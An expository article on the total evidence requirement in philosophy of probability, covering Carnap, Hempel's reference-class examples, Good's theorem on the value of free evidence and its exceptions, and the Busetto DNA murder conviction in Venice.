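# The total evidence requirement and how formal decision procedures represent relevant considerations

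## The rule that all relevant evidence must be used

The total evidence requirement is the rule that a probability used to guide a decision should rest on all the relevant evidence the reasoner has. The rule comes from the philosophy of science, but it concerns anyone who forecasts, diagnoses or judges, as well as the formal procedures that people build to help with such work, such as scoring formulas and diagnostic programs. Such a procedure can use a fact only if somebody has represented it there as a state of the world, a variable, a rule or a piece of text. How well the procedure can meet the requirement therefore depends on what its builders put in and how much work that takes.

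### Carnap's rule and its ancestors

Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher, gave the requirement its name while he was building an inductive logic: a system that assigns to any hypothesis and any body of evidence a number for how strongly the evidence supports the hypothesis. Carnap (1947), in *On the application of inductive logic*, took up the step from such a system to its use, and his *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) contains the wording that later writers quote. Whoever applies inductive logic to what they know must take "the total evidence available" as the basis for the degree of confirmation. Carnap allowed one economy. A reasoner may work from a smaller body of evidence E1 if the remainder, E2, is irrelevant to the hypothesis H, which means that adding it changes nothing:

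P(H | E1 and E2) = P(H | E1)

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap regarded the total evidence requirement as part of the methodology of induction. Inductive logic itself yields a number for any evidence entered, but it doesn't specify which evidence a particular person should enter.

The idea is much older than its name. Jacob Bernoulli, a founder of mathematical probability, had a maxim that we must take into account all the information we have. John Maynard Keynes restated it in 1921 using the "weight" of an argument, his term for the amount of relevant evidence behind it. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. In Keynes's terms, Bernoulli's maxim is that we should follow the argument with the greatest weight among those whose premises we know.

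Carnap allows evidence to be left out only if the probability is exactly the same with or without it, which is a demanding condition. A well-tested theory can sometimes show that the condition is met. Ten milligrams of radon will almost certainly shrink to between two and three milligrams in 7.64 days, and physicists may ignore the sample's temperature because the theory of radioactivity implies that it makes no difference. Doctors and employers rarely have such a theory, and when they call evidence irrelevant, they usually mean that it is probably unimportant. Pieces of evidence can also cancel each other out. If one test result raises the probability of a disease and another lowers it by as much, the pair meets Carnap's condition and a doctor may drop both, but dropping only one distorts the answer. Keynes counted such a pair as relevant because it adds weight even when it doesn't change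 the probability.

### Two true statistics and two opposite forecasts

Carl Hempel's *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962) shows what goes wrong when people don't follow this rule. Hempel had noticed the problem in 1945 and asked Carnap about it. Carnap replied that it was one of several apparent paradoxes that arise when people violate the rule.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel* gives a numerical example from Hempel about a medical forecast. Jones has a sound heart and has just had his appendix out. Of all people with sound hearts who had this operation in the past decade, 93% recovered uneventfully. But Jones is also in his eighties with serious kidney failure, and his appendix had ruptured before the operation. Among patients like that, 8% recovered uneventfully. Both statistics are true. Two forecasters could do the arithmetic correctly and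 still disagree, with one citing the 93% and nearly sure that Jones will recover uneventfully, and the other citing the 8% and about as sure that he won't.

Deductive arguments cannot conflict in this way. If all sodium salts turn a flame yellow and this crystal is a sodium salt, it will turn the flame yellow whatever else is true of it, so adding premises cannot make the argument invalid. Adding premises to a probabilistic argument, however, can weaken it. Hempel explained the conflict by treating probability as a relation between a hypothesis and some evidence. The two forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, since one is relative to evidence about Jones's heart and the other to evidence about his age, kidneys and appendix. But the doctor still does not know which probability to act on. The total evidence requirement resolves this, because the probabilities of recovery and non-recovery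 relative to a single consistent body of evidence add up to one, so they cannot both be high.

The clash does not depend on a lucky choice of statistics. Hempel took a patient on penicillin for a streptococcal infection, which nearly always clears up quickly with that treatment, and defined an artificial class: this patient's case plus all the treated cases that did not clear up quickly. The patient belongs to the class, and almost every member of it fails to recover quickly, so the same style of argument now predicts that the patient will not recover quickly. Hempel got the same result without naming the patient, by using the patient's exact age, height, blood pressure and so on to define the class.

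People who estimate probabilities from frequencies know this as the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the estimator has to choose one. Hans Reichenbach, with whom Hempel had studied in Berlin, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. To judge whether tomorrow's flight will arrive safely, one would use the record of the same airline's scheduled flights in similar weather, not the record of all flights. Gerhard Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, treats Reichenbach's rule as the total evidence requirement applied to a prediction about a single case.

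The rule is hard to follow. Neither statistic covers the narrowest class for Jones, which is patients in their eighties with kidney failure, a ruptured appendix and a sound heart. Anyone who gives him an 8% chance is assuming that a sound heart makes little difference among people who are otherwise so ill. That may be true, but the statistics don't establish it. Hempel gave an abstract case in which the probability of some result is 0.9999 in one class, 0.0001 in another, 0.9997 in their overlap, and 0.00002 once a third characteristic is added. Each narrowing can therefore reverse the forecast, and narrower classes also have fewer recorded cases. Hempel's working version of the rule uses the narrowest class for which the evidence supplies a statistical law, and he warned that it needs discretion. Suppose a law gives the case at hand a 99.99% chance of some result, while a report describes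 10,000 other cases that share a further feature with it, none of which had that result. The rule excludes the report because it is not a law.

### A decision about Jones

An example shows why the choice of evidence matters. Suppose the hospital must decide tonight where to put Jones. In decision theory, *acts* are the options, *states* are the ways the world might turn out, and an *outcome* is what results from an act in a given state. The numbers in the table are invented utilities, which measure how good each outcome is.

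| Act | Uneventful recovery | Complications |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ward | 10 | 0 |
| Intensive-care bed | 8 | 6 |

The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states. With a 0.93 probability of uneventful recovery, the ordinary ward scores 0.93 × 10 + 0.07 × 0 = 9.3 and the intensive-care bed scores 0.93 × 8 + 0.07 × 6 = 7.86, so Jones goes to the ward. With a probability of 0.08, the scores are 0.8 and 6.16, so he goes to intensive care. The two acts tie at a probability of 0.75. Schurz points out that these probabilities should agree with frequencies, because otherwise the expected utilities will not match the average results people actually get over many decisions, and maximizing them may do no good.

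*Conditionalization* means that a reasoner who learns E replaces the old probability of H with the old probability of H given E. Suppose that 930 of 1,000 patients with sound hearts recovered uneventfully, but only two of the 25 who were in their eighties with kidney failure and a ruptured appendix did. A doctor who knows only that Jones has a sound heart gives him a 0.93 probability of an uneventful recovery. When the doctor reads in Jones's file that he belongs to the group of 25, she sets aside the other 975 patients, and the probability falls to two out of 25, or 0.08.

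Evidence is *relevant* when it changes the probability in this way, given what the reasoner has already taken into account. It need not change the act. A blood test that lowered the probability from 0.93 to 0.90 would be relevant even though Jones would still go to the ward. A *consideration* is a fact or value that bears on which option is best, and it need not be evidence about his recovery. For example, another patient may need the last intensive-care bed more urgently, but the table has no entry for that fact.

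### The argument from coherence

Some philosophers have doubted that the requirement adds anything. Bayesians treat a person's degrees of belief as probabilities and call them coherent when they obey the probability axioms. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, argued that coherent beliefs already take in all the evidence their owner considers relevant, and Hempel had made a similar argument in 1960. The derivation is short. For any H and E,

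P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

Somebody who is certain of E gives not-E a probability of zero, so the last term is zero. The remaining term, P(H and E), equals P(H | E) × P(E), and since P(E) is one, P(H) = P(H | E). The probability of H therefore already takes E into account. Near-certainty gives nearly the same result. If P(E) is 0.99 and P(H | E) is 0.08, then P(H) must lie between about 0.079 and 0.089. On this view, a coherent doctor who is sure of everything in Jones's file cannot assign probabilities of both 0.93 and 0.08 to Jones's recovery at the same time. Suppes thought the case seemed paradoxical because it confused the doctor's beliefs before and after he learned the facts about Jones. The two figures are conditional probabilities he held before learning those facts, and he has a new set of probabilities afterwards.

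Suppes was also suspicious of the requirement because deductive logic has no such rule, and he thought it odd that a wholly new principle should appear as soon as reasoning becomes probabilistic. Besides, people forecast the weather and catch balls without listing their evidence, and if Jones were a friend, what we know about him might be "beyond imagining".

Schurz finds the coherence argument insufficient because real people do not carry a complete set of probabilities in their heads. Someone who wonders whether it will rain tomorrow recalls a few cues that seem relevant and estimates the probability from those. For such a person the requirement has real content, since it means retrieving all the relevant cues they know and not stopping at the first that comes to mind. Someone who has seen two conflicting forecasts, for example, may not rely on one and forget the other.

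His other point applies even to perfect Bayesians. The axioms constrain how beliefs fit together, but they allow a person to dismiss an unwelcome fact by doubting it. Suppose Jones's daughter dislikes the report on his kidneys, age and appendix. If she lowers her probability that it is accurate from 0.99 to 0.5, and gives him a 0.95 chance of uneventful recovery if it is wrong, her probability that he recovers uneventfully becomes 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.52. If she had no reason for the doubt, she was wrong to discount evidence because she disliked it, but she broke no axiom, so ruling this out requires more than coherence. Hempel and Suppes's derivation is correct, but it describes beliefs that already take the evidence into account and leaves open how a person should arrive at them.

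### Using, representing and gathering evidence

Discussions of total evidence tend to treat three demands as one, though in practice someone can meet one without meeting the others. The first is to use the evidence you have, which is the demand Carnap's wording covers and the one Schurz's forgetful forecaster fails to meet. The second is to represent what bears on the choice, and the third is to gather more evidence when it is easy to get.

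Suppes recognized that his argument left the hard problem of representation unsolved. A person's senses take in far more than anyone could condition on, and conditional probability doesn't determine what to attend to. Everyone agrees that a man who keeps listening to music in a burning house is irrational, but nobody has stated the general principle he violates. The problem is easy to miss in statistics and inductive logic because the work starts after someone has chosen the variables or the formal language. Suppes called that choice "the largest single decision determining how information will be processed". The hospital's table, which has two states, is an example of what the statistician L. J. Savage called a small world, a simplified problem that keeps only some distinctions. Its users could condition faithfully on every line of Jones's file and still choose badly, because the table omits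 the other patient. Adding facts makes the table grow quickly, though. Ten yes-or-no facts, if every combination is possible, produce 1,024 states, each of which needs a probability and a utility for every act.

The demand to gather evidence goes beyond Bernoulli's maxim. Keynes wondered whether to add a second maxim, that we should get all the information we can, and he cited John Locke's remark that whoever judges without informing himself as fully as he is able "cannot acquit himself of judging amiss". But at some point more inquiry is clearly not worth the trouble, and Keynes could find no evident principle for locating that point. McLaughlin (1970), in *Rationality and Total Evidence*, went further and argued that on any of the usual readings of the requirement, it would be unreasonable to conduct inquiry so as to fulfil it. A rational inquirer should look for the optimal amount of evidence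 instead of all of it. This advice is sensible, but following it requires some way of telling what a further piece of evidence is worth.

In 1957 the British philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked the more basic question of why anyone should seek new evidence at all. If a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, as Keynes and Carnap held, then 0.93 is the right figure for Jones given only his sound heart, and it remains right relative to that evidence even after someone reads the rest of the file. A doctor who leaves the file shut makes no logical error and ignores nothing he or she knows, so the duty to use the evidence one has gives the doctor no reason to open it. The British statistician I. J. Good gave a reason in 1967 by proving that, under certain assumptions, free evidence can never lower the expected utility of a decision.

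## An umbrella and a barometer: why free evidence should help, and when it does not

Evidence is *free* if a person can obtain and use it without giving anything up. According to Good's theorem, looking at free evidence and then choosing an act has at least as high an expected utility as choosing straight away, and a higher one if there is a chance that the evidence will change the choice for the better.

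Schurz illustrates the theorem with a hiker who leaves today for a mountain tour tomorrow and must decide whether to take an umbrella. The region is sunny, and the probability of rain is 0.2. Taking the umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't. Leaving it at home is worth 0 either way, because the utilities measure only the difference the umbrella makes. The expected utility of taking it is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2, so a hiker who knows nothing more should leave it at home.

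The hiker also has a barometer. If it has fallen, the probability of rain is 0.95, and if it hasn't, the probability is 0.15. These figures determine how often the barometer falls, because they have to average out at 0.2. Writing F for a fall,

P(F) × 0.95 + (1 − P(F)) × 0.15 = 0.2

so P(F) is 0.0625, or one day in sixteen. Over 1,600 typical days, the numbers come out like this:

| | Rainy days | Dry days | Total value of taking the umbrella |
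|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer falls | 95 | 5 | 95 × 3 − 5 = 280 |
| Barometer does not fall | 225 | 1,275 | 225 × 3 − 1,275 = −600 |

A hiker who always takes the umbrella gets a total utility of −320, one who never takes it gets 0, and one who takes it only when the barometer has fallen gets 280, or 0.175 a day. Looking at the barometer therefore raises the expected utility of each day's decision from 0 to 0.175.

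### The proof

Good's proof has two steps. The first is about a fixed act, which the hiker will perform whatever the barometer reads. Sorting the days by barometer reading doesn't change what happens on any of them, so the value of always taking the umbrella is still 280 − 600 = −320. In general, for any act A,

EU(A) = P(F) × EU(A | F) + P(not-F) × EU(A | not-F)

where EU(A | F) is the expected utility of A once the person has learned F. The equation holds because P(F) × P(rain | F) is just the probability of a fall followed by rain. Adding the probability of rain without a fall gives back the original probability of rain.

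In the second step the hiker chooses after looking. Let B be the best fixed act, which here is leaving the umbrella at home. After each reading she can still choose B, so the best act for that reading is at least as good as B. Because this is true for every reading, it is also true on average, and by the first step the average for B is B's original expected utility. Her expected utility is strictly higher if some reading that might occur makes another act better than B, as a fall does here.

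Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give a compact version for any number of acts and pieces of evidence. Write f(j, k) for the probability of evidence k times the expected utility of act j given that evidence. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is the value of looking and then picking the best act each time, and the right side is the value of the best single act. The inequality holds for any utilities. Schurz points out that it would hold even if a dictator punished people for carrying umbrellas in the rain.

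Free evidence can also be worth nothing. The hiker should take the umbrella only if the probability of rain is above 0.25, so a less accurate barometer that moved that probability only to 0.24 or 0.15 would never change her choice.

The theorem usually carries Good's name, but Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, credits Janina Hosiasson, who proved it in *Mind* in 1931. Frank Ramsey had also worked it out in notes that he never published, and David Blackwell and Savage published versions in the 1950s. Hosiasson's result was more general than the one people usually quote. She showed that if one of two free sources reveals everything the other does and more, using the fuller source has at least as high an expected utility as using the other.

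True evidence can still leave someone worse off. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average. If this person learns that it isn't raining, going out becomes worth 10 on average, so they go out. But if it is windy, they get 6 when they could have had 8. The theorem is about the utility the person expects, on average, before looking. Finding out whether it is raining raises that from 8 to about 9.3.

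The philosopher Paul Horwich objected that the proof covers only practical choices, whereas a scientist may want evidence without having anything to decide. Schurz replies that making a prediction is also an act, with a score as its utility. In the hiker's region, somebody who always predicts a dry day is right on 1,280 of the 1,600 days, while somebody who predicts rain whenever the barometer falls is right on 1,370.

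### Gathering evidence and using it

Good took his theorem to show that the total evidence requirement follows from maximizing expected utility. Bradley and Steele object that this conflates using evidence with gathering it. The theorem supports gathering more evidence, but it assumes that the person will use whatever evidence they find, since the expected utilities after looking are calculated by conditionalizing on that evidence.

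A related argument, which Pettigrew credits to Peter Brown, narrows this gap by comparing plans for responding to the evidence. The hiker has four: always take the umbrella (−0.2), never take it (0), take it only if the barometer falls (0.175), and take it only if the barometer doesn't fall (−0.375). The best plan is the one she would follow by conditionalizing, and Brown showed that this holds generally under the theorem's assumptions. Someone who decides in advance how to treat a piece of evidence should therefore decide to use it.

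This answers Ayer's question about the doctor who leaves Jones's file shut. Sending all 1,000 patients with sound hearts to the ordinary ward gives an average utility of 9.3. If the doctor reads the files and sends the 25 who are as ill as Jones to intensive care, the average rises to about 9.43. The argument also counts against Jones's daughter, who doubted the report only because she disliked it. Before she knew what the report contained, she would have had no reason to plan to believe good news and doubt bad news.

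Good's proof depends on several assumptions:

1. Obtaining and using the evidence costs nothing, and knowing it doesn't change how good any outcome is.
2. The probabilities of the states don't depend on which act the person chooses or on whether the person looks.
3. The person has one definite probability for each state.
4. The person chooses the act with the highest expected utility.
5. The evidence is true, and the possible pieces of evidence form a *partition*, which means that exactly one of them holds in each state.
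6. The person will conditionalize on the evidence and expects to do so.

The probabilities also have to be good estimates, which is hard to ensure when they come from small samples. Some of these assumptions are easier to relax than others. For example, the hiker may only glimpse the barometer in poor light and be unsure what it reads. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to such evidence by representing it as likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable the glimpse would be if the barometer showed one reading rather than another.

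### The costs of learning and thinking

Gathering evidence usually takes time, effort or money, and the simplest way to account for this is to subtract that loss from the evidence's value. The barometer is worth 0.175 to the hiker, so she should consult it if the loss from doing so is smaller than that. Even a perfect forecast would be worth only 0.6, because it would let her gain 3 on the one day in five when it rains and lose nothing on the others. McLaughlin's rational inquirer can use this calculation to work out what the next piece of evidence is worth, and a diagnostic program can use it to choose the next test. Pettigrew adds that people can compare the result with the value of other evidence or of doing something else, such as making a sandwich.

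Sometimes knowing something makes an option less valuable. Bradley and Steele imagine someone choosing between a walk and reading *Murder on the Orient Express* when a friend offers to reveal the murderer. The friend charges nothing, but the novel is less fun for a reader who knows the ending. The information changes the utility of reading, so it isn't free in Good's sense, and the case is not a counterexample to his theorem.

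The effort of thinking is harder to account for. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler quotes Savage on a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things the person already knows, so a perfectly coherent bettor would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that allowed for this but suspected, but could not prove, that such a theory would lead to paradox. Subtraction is no longer an easy remedy, because a person has to think to work out what more thinking would be worth.

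### When looking changes the situation

The hiker's choice neither affects the weather nor is evidence about it. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser's act is evidence about the state. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000 in an open box and either $1 million or nothing in a closed one. The chooser may take both boxes or only the closed one. The predictor put in the million only if he expected the chooser to take just the closed box.

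*Evidential decision theory* weighs outcomes by their probabilities given the act, so it values taking only the closed box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. Suppose the chooser may first look inside the closed box for free. Whatever is there, taking both boxes then brings $1,000 more, so a chooser who looks will take both. The predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. Looking is therefore worth about $11,000, and an evidential decision theorist should refuse to look. *Causal decision theory* counts only what an act brings about. Its followers take both boxes anyway, so they lose nothing by looking. But Das notes in *The Value of Biased Information* that they too have to reject some free evidence in cases where the act changes the state.

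Schurz replies that advice about what to do makes sense only if people can follow it. If a past event fixes what the chooser will do, advising a different act is pointless, and advising the same act is superfluous. This argument is persuasive if the predictor cannot be wrong, but less so if he is right 99% of the time because he knows people's habits. A waiter may predict a regular customer's order almost perfectly, but the customer can still order something else.

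Other people can create the same dependence. Wheeler retells a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which Ben chooses a safe option or one of two gambles, and Anna chooses whether to cooperate. With one choice of payoffs, Ben gets 2 from the safe option, 3 from one gamble and 0 from the other if Anna cooperates, and a third as much if she refuses. He thinks each gamble is equally likely to be the better one. Anna gets 2 from cooperating if Ben plays safe and 0 if he gambles, and she always gets 1 from refusing.

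If Ben doesn't know which gamble is good, each is worth only 1.5 to him on average, so he plays safe. Anna cooperates, and both get 2. If Ben learns which gamble is good, and Anna knows this, she expects him to gamble and stops cooperating. Ben then gets 1. He would have been better off turning down the information, but only because Anna knew he had it. If he had learned it secretly, she would have cooperated and he would have got 3. Osborne concluded that information can harm players in games but cannot harm a person who decides alone. Wheeler disagrees, and his counterexample involves a person whose probabilities are not definite numbers.

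### A fair coin and a claim of unknown probability

People often have too little evidence to settle on one probability for a claim. Some philosophers represent a person's belief in such cases by an *imprecise probability*, which is a set of probability functions instead of one. If somebody has no idea whether a claim p is true, the probabilities that these functions give p may cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

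Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and hides it. A bet pays 3 if the coin landed heads and −1 if it landed tails, so its expected value is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1. Let p be a claim that has nothing to do with the coin, and suppose the bettor has no idea whether p is true. A friend who knows how the coin landed and whether p is true offers to reveal, for free, only whether "the coin landed heads" and p have the same truth value.

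Take any one probability q for p. "Heads" and p are both true with probability q/2, and both false with probability (1 − q)/2. These add up to 1/2, so

P(heads | same truth value) = (q/2) ÷ (1/2) = q

If the friend reports that the truth values differ, the probability of heads becomes 1 − q. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, either report spreads the probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to that whole range. Philosophers and statisticians call this *dilation*. In Wheeler's example, the unrelated claim is that Germany will win the next World Cup. He puts its probability between 0.1 and 0.9, so the probability of the event he bets on spreads from 1/2 to that range.

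Such an uninformative report can have this effect because its bearing on the coin toss depends on how likely p is. A report of "same" would make heads almost certain if p were almost certainly true, and tails almost certain if p were almost certainly false. A bettor who knows nothing about p therefore doesn't know whether the report supports heads or tails, or how strongly.

The bettor's next choice depends on how she makes decisions with a set of probabilities. One proposal is to pick the act whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. Before the report, the bet has an expected utility of 1 under every probability in the set, so she accepts it. Afterwards its lowest expected utility is −1, while refusing is worth 0, so she refuses. She can foresee this because either report would have the same effect. Hearing the friend therefore leaves her with 0 instead of an expected 1, and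 she would pay any amount below 1 to avoid it.

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld had already shown in 2008, in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, that people with imprecise probabilities may effectively pay to avoid free evidence. Bradley and Steele explain how this can happen, even though the theorem holds for each probability in the set, by comparing the set to a committee. A member who is sure that p is true would bet only after a report of "same", and one who is sure that p is false would bet only after a report of "different". Each values the report at 1.5, because each imagines deciding alone. But the committee decides together, and if it always guards against the worst case, it will refuse the bet after either report. Knowing this, both members would rather not hear the report.

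Bradley and Steele's remedy is a more permissive rule, which excludes an act only if every probability in the set favours some other act. Under this rule, the bettor may accept or refuse the bet after the report. Each committee member's preferred plan remains possible, and by Good's theorem that member expects the plan to do at least as well as choosing without the report. The rule therefore never requires anyone to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes allows people to pay to avoid it. Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities can do better. The example could also be taken as a reason to insist on definite probabilities, but they regard that as a last resort.

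Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, suggests another account of valuing evidence, in which people value it if they defer to their better-informed selves as they would to an expert. One natural version of this idea fails because it requires a person to adopt now any probability she knows she will have later. The bettor knows that her probability of heads will spread, so she would have to spread it now, although she knows the coin is fair.

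Molinari's *Strong Total Trust* requires the present self to find a bet favourable on the supposition that the informed self would find it favourable on every probability in her set. A weaker version requires only that the present self not want to take the other side of the bet. Molinari proves that people with imprecise probabilities who conditionalize always meet the stronger version. The informed self finds a given bet favourable after certain pieces of evidence, and after each of them the bet has a positive expected value on every probability in the set. On the supposition that she will receive one of these pieces of evidence, the present self's expected value for the bet is an average of those positive values, so it is positive on every probability too.

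This shows that dilation is compatible with trusting one's informed self, but it won't persuade the cautious bettor to listen to her friend. After either report, some probabilities make the bet on heads favourable and others don't, so the informed self has no settled view of the bet for the present self to share. Molinari accepts that bettors like her may still pay to avoid free evidence, and leaves open whether the principles yield similar guidance when there are more than two options.

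### Caution about risk

People who have definite probabilities may also turn down free evidence if they dislike risk in a way that expected utility doesn't allow. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a person starts with the worst outcome of an act and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p², a one-half chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of it. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, applies the theory to two lotteries:

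| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (1/3) | State 3 (1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The risk-weighted value of lottery 1 is 0 + 1 × (1/2)² + 1 × (1/6)², or about 0.28. Lottery 2's is −1 + 1 × (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)², or about 0.14, so the person prefers lottery 1. Suppose she can first find out, for free, whether state 3 holds. If it does, both lotteries pay 0. If it doesn't, the probabilities of states 1 and 2 rise to 1/3 and 2/3. Lottery 1 is then worth about 1.11 and lottery 2 about 1.22, so she switches to lottery 2. Looking therefore amounts to choosing lottery 2, which she now values half as much as lottery 1, so she would rather not look. Someone who maximizes expected utility would choose lottery 2 with or without looking, so the evidence would do no harm.

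Many people have preferences that lead to the same result. The French economist Maurice Allais described a lottery with 100 tickets. In the first choice, a person can take £1 million whichever ticket is drawn, or a gamble that pays £1 million on tickets 1 to 89, nothing on ticket 90 and £5 million on tickets 91 to 100. The second choice is the same except that tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing under either option. Allais claimed that many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of £5 million in the second, and that they are rational to do so.

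Pettigrew points out that if they first learn that their ticket isn't one of the first 89, the two choices become identical, so whatever they then prefer must reverse one of their original preferences. In one of the two choices, they would therefore rather not learn whether their ticket is one of the first 89. Some philosophers and economists count this against theories that permit such preferences, while others conclude that free evidence isn't always valuable. Which response is right depends on whether a person may reasonably care about how outcomes are spread across all the states, including states that the evidence would rule out.

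### Evidence that people cannot fully identify

Good's proof also assumes that people can tell which evidence they have received. The philosopher Timothy Williamson devised a counterexample with an unmarked clock, and Ye gives a version in which a single hand points to one of four positions, numbered 1 to 4 around a circle. From a distance, an observer can narrow the position down to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 1, her evidence is that it is at 4, 1 or 2. She cannot tell that this is exactly her evidence, because if she could, she would infer that the hand is at 1.

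One bet pays 0.4 if the hand's position is even and −0.6 if it is odd, and another reverses these payoffs. Before looking, the observer thinks all four positions are equally likely, so each bet is worth −0.1 to her and she refuses both. If she looks when the hand is at 1, two of her three remaining positions are even, so she bets on even and loses 0.6. She bets on the wrong parity at every other position too, so she is certain to lose if she looks.

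One could dismiss the clock example by denying that evidence works like this, so Das uses a case that needs weaker assumptions. Somebody is about to look at a wall and smell it. The probability that the wall is red and made of sandalwood is 0.99. There is a 0.005 chance that it is white sandalwood under red light, and a 0.005 chance that it is red but made of ordinary wood sprayed with sandalwood perfume. In all three cases, it will look red and smell of sandalwood.

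Das assumes that our evidence can include facts about the world, such as that the wall is red, and not just how things appear to us. If the wall is red sandalwood, the person learns that it is red and that it is sandalwood, and the probability that it is red sandalwood rises to 1. If it is white sandalwood, she learns only that it is sandalwood. This rules out ordinary wood but not red sandalwood, whose probability rises to 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. The case of red ordinary wood works the same way, so the probability rises whatever the truth is.

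She must choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood and a certain payment of 0.9925. Before inspecting the wall, she values the bet at 0.99, so she prefers the payment. After inspecting it, she will prefer the bet whatever she sees. As she judges it now, inspecting the wall lowers the value of her decision from 0.9925 to 0.99.

An obvious reply is that she learns only that the wall looks red and smells of sandalwood. She knew this would happen, so her probability should stay at 0.99 and the problem disappears. But this reply requires a narrow view of evidence, on which the fact that a wall is red is never part of anyone's evidence, even when they see it in good light. Another reply, which Pettigrew credits to Miriam Schoenfield, is that people should condition on the fact that they received a certain piece of evidence. The clock's observer could then work out exactly where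 the hand is, but only if she knows what her evidence is, and in the example she doesn't.

Kevin Dorst and colleagues have found the exact condition under which looking never has a lower expected utility than not looking, whatever the decision. The condition, which they call *Total Trust*, applies to any quantity and any threshold. If a person supposes that her later self will expect the quantity to be at least the threshold, then on that supposition she must expect the same now. The person at the wall violates Total Trust because she now expects the bet to pay 0.99, although her later self is certain to expect more than 0.9925. Molinari's principles adapt Total Trust to imprecise probabilities.

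### Keeping to a plan

Savage thought it almost obvious that evidence cannot hurt, because a person is free to ignore it. The coin bettor could hear her friend's report and bet as if she hadn't, but she loses out because she no longer wants to after hearing it. Ye's more general principle, which is based on this point, is that more evidence is always at least as good as less if the person is certain to follow the plan that looked best beforehand, among the plans the evidence makes available.

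The argument is that evidence adds to the available plans without removing any. The hiker without a barometer can only take the umbrella or leave it. With one, she can still do either, or she can base her choice on the reading. Because she keeps her original options, her best plan with the barometer cannot be worse than her best plan without it.

Ye extends this to comparisons between sources. Suppose one forecaster is right 90% of the time and another 80% of the time, in both cases whether or not it rains. If the better forecaster's predictions are reversed at random one time in eight, they are right with probability 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. A person with the better forecaster can therefore achieve anything they could have achieved with the poorer one by adding this noise.

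A person who keeps to her plan avoids the losses described above. The coin bettor can plan to accept the bet whatever her friend reports. That plan is worth 1 under every probability in her set, so hearing the report does not make her worse off. Someone who follows Buchak's theory can plan to stay with lottery 1, and the person observing the clock can plan to refuse both bets.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to keep to such a plan. Defenders of *resolute choice* think a person should settle on the best overall plan and carry it out. Defenders of *sophisticated choice*, including Bradley and Steele, think people should predict what they will want later and choose accordingly now. They compare the chooser to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to jump overboard when he heard the sirens. On their view, the person with the two lotteries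 gains nothing by planning on lottery 1 if she will prefer lottery 2 when the time comes.

This disagreement doesn't matter to the hiker. When Good's assumptions hold, the plan that looks best beforehand recommends an act that still looks best after the reading. In the exceptional cases, the planned act no longer looks best once the evidence is in, so a resolute person has to act against her updated judgment. The coin bettor who keeps to her plan bets as if the probability of heads were still 1/2, although her total evidence now supports only a range from 0 to 1. She can accept free evidence without loss, but only by basing her decision on a probability that leaves some of it out.

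## A Venice murder conviction that rested on one DNA result

By the time a criminal case comes to trial, the laboratories have usually finished their tests, and the court needs only time to consider the results. Good's theorem gives the court a reason to use them all. Taroni, Aitken and colleagues argue in *The principle of total evidence reprised* (2024) that Italian judges failed to do this when they convicted Monica Busetto of murdering her neighbour. She was in prison when the paper came out, and another court acquitted her in November 2026.

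### The necklace and the confession

On 20 December 2012, somebody killed Lida Taffi Pamio, 87, in her flat in Mestre, on the mainland side of Venice. The killer hit her with a nutcracker, strangled her and stabbed her dozens of times. According to Il Post's *La storia della donna assolta dopo 12 anni di carcere* (2026), investigators came to suspect Busetto, a hospital care worker who lived across the landing, because they saw no sign of forced entry and no footprints on the stairs.

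Taffi Pamio's necklace was missing, and investigators found a broken one in Busetto's jewellery box. Busetto said it was a family piece that she hadn't touched for years. The prosecution said she had torn it from the victim's neck. The first laboratory to test the necklace found no DNA on it. Some months later a second recovered about three picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA and obtained a complete profile that matched the victim's. The match became the main evidence against Busetto, and at the end of 2014 a Venice court sentenced her to 24 years and six months.

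A year later, police arrested Susanna Lazzarini for killing another elderly woman in Mestre. Lazzarini's mother had been a friend of both victims. Lazzarini confessed to killing Taffi Pamio too, and the authorities released Busetto to await her appeal. Lazzarini confirmed her confession in three interviews, but in a fourth she said that she had left the door open and that Busetto had come in and joined her in stabbing the victim. The appeal court convicted Busetto again and raised her sentence to life. The judge in Lazzarini's case sentenced her to 30 years for both murders and did not accept that Busetto had taken part in the first.

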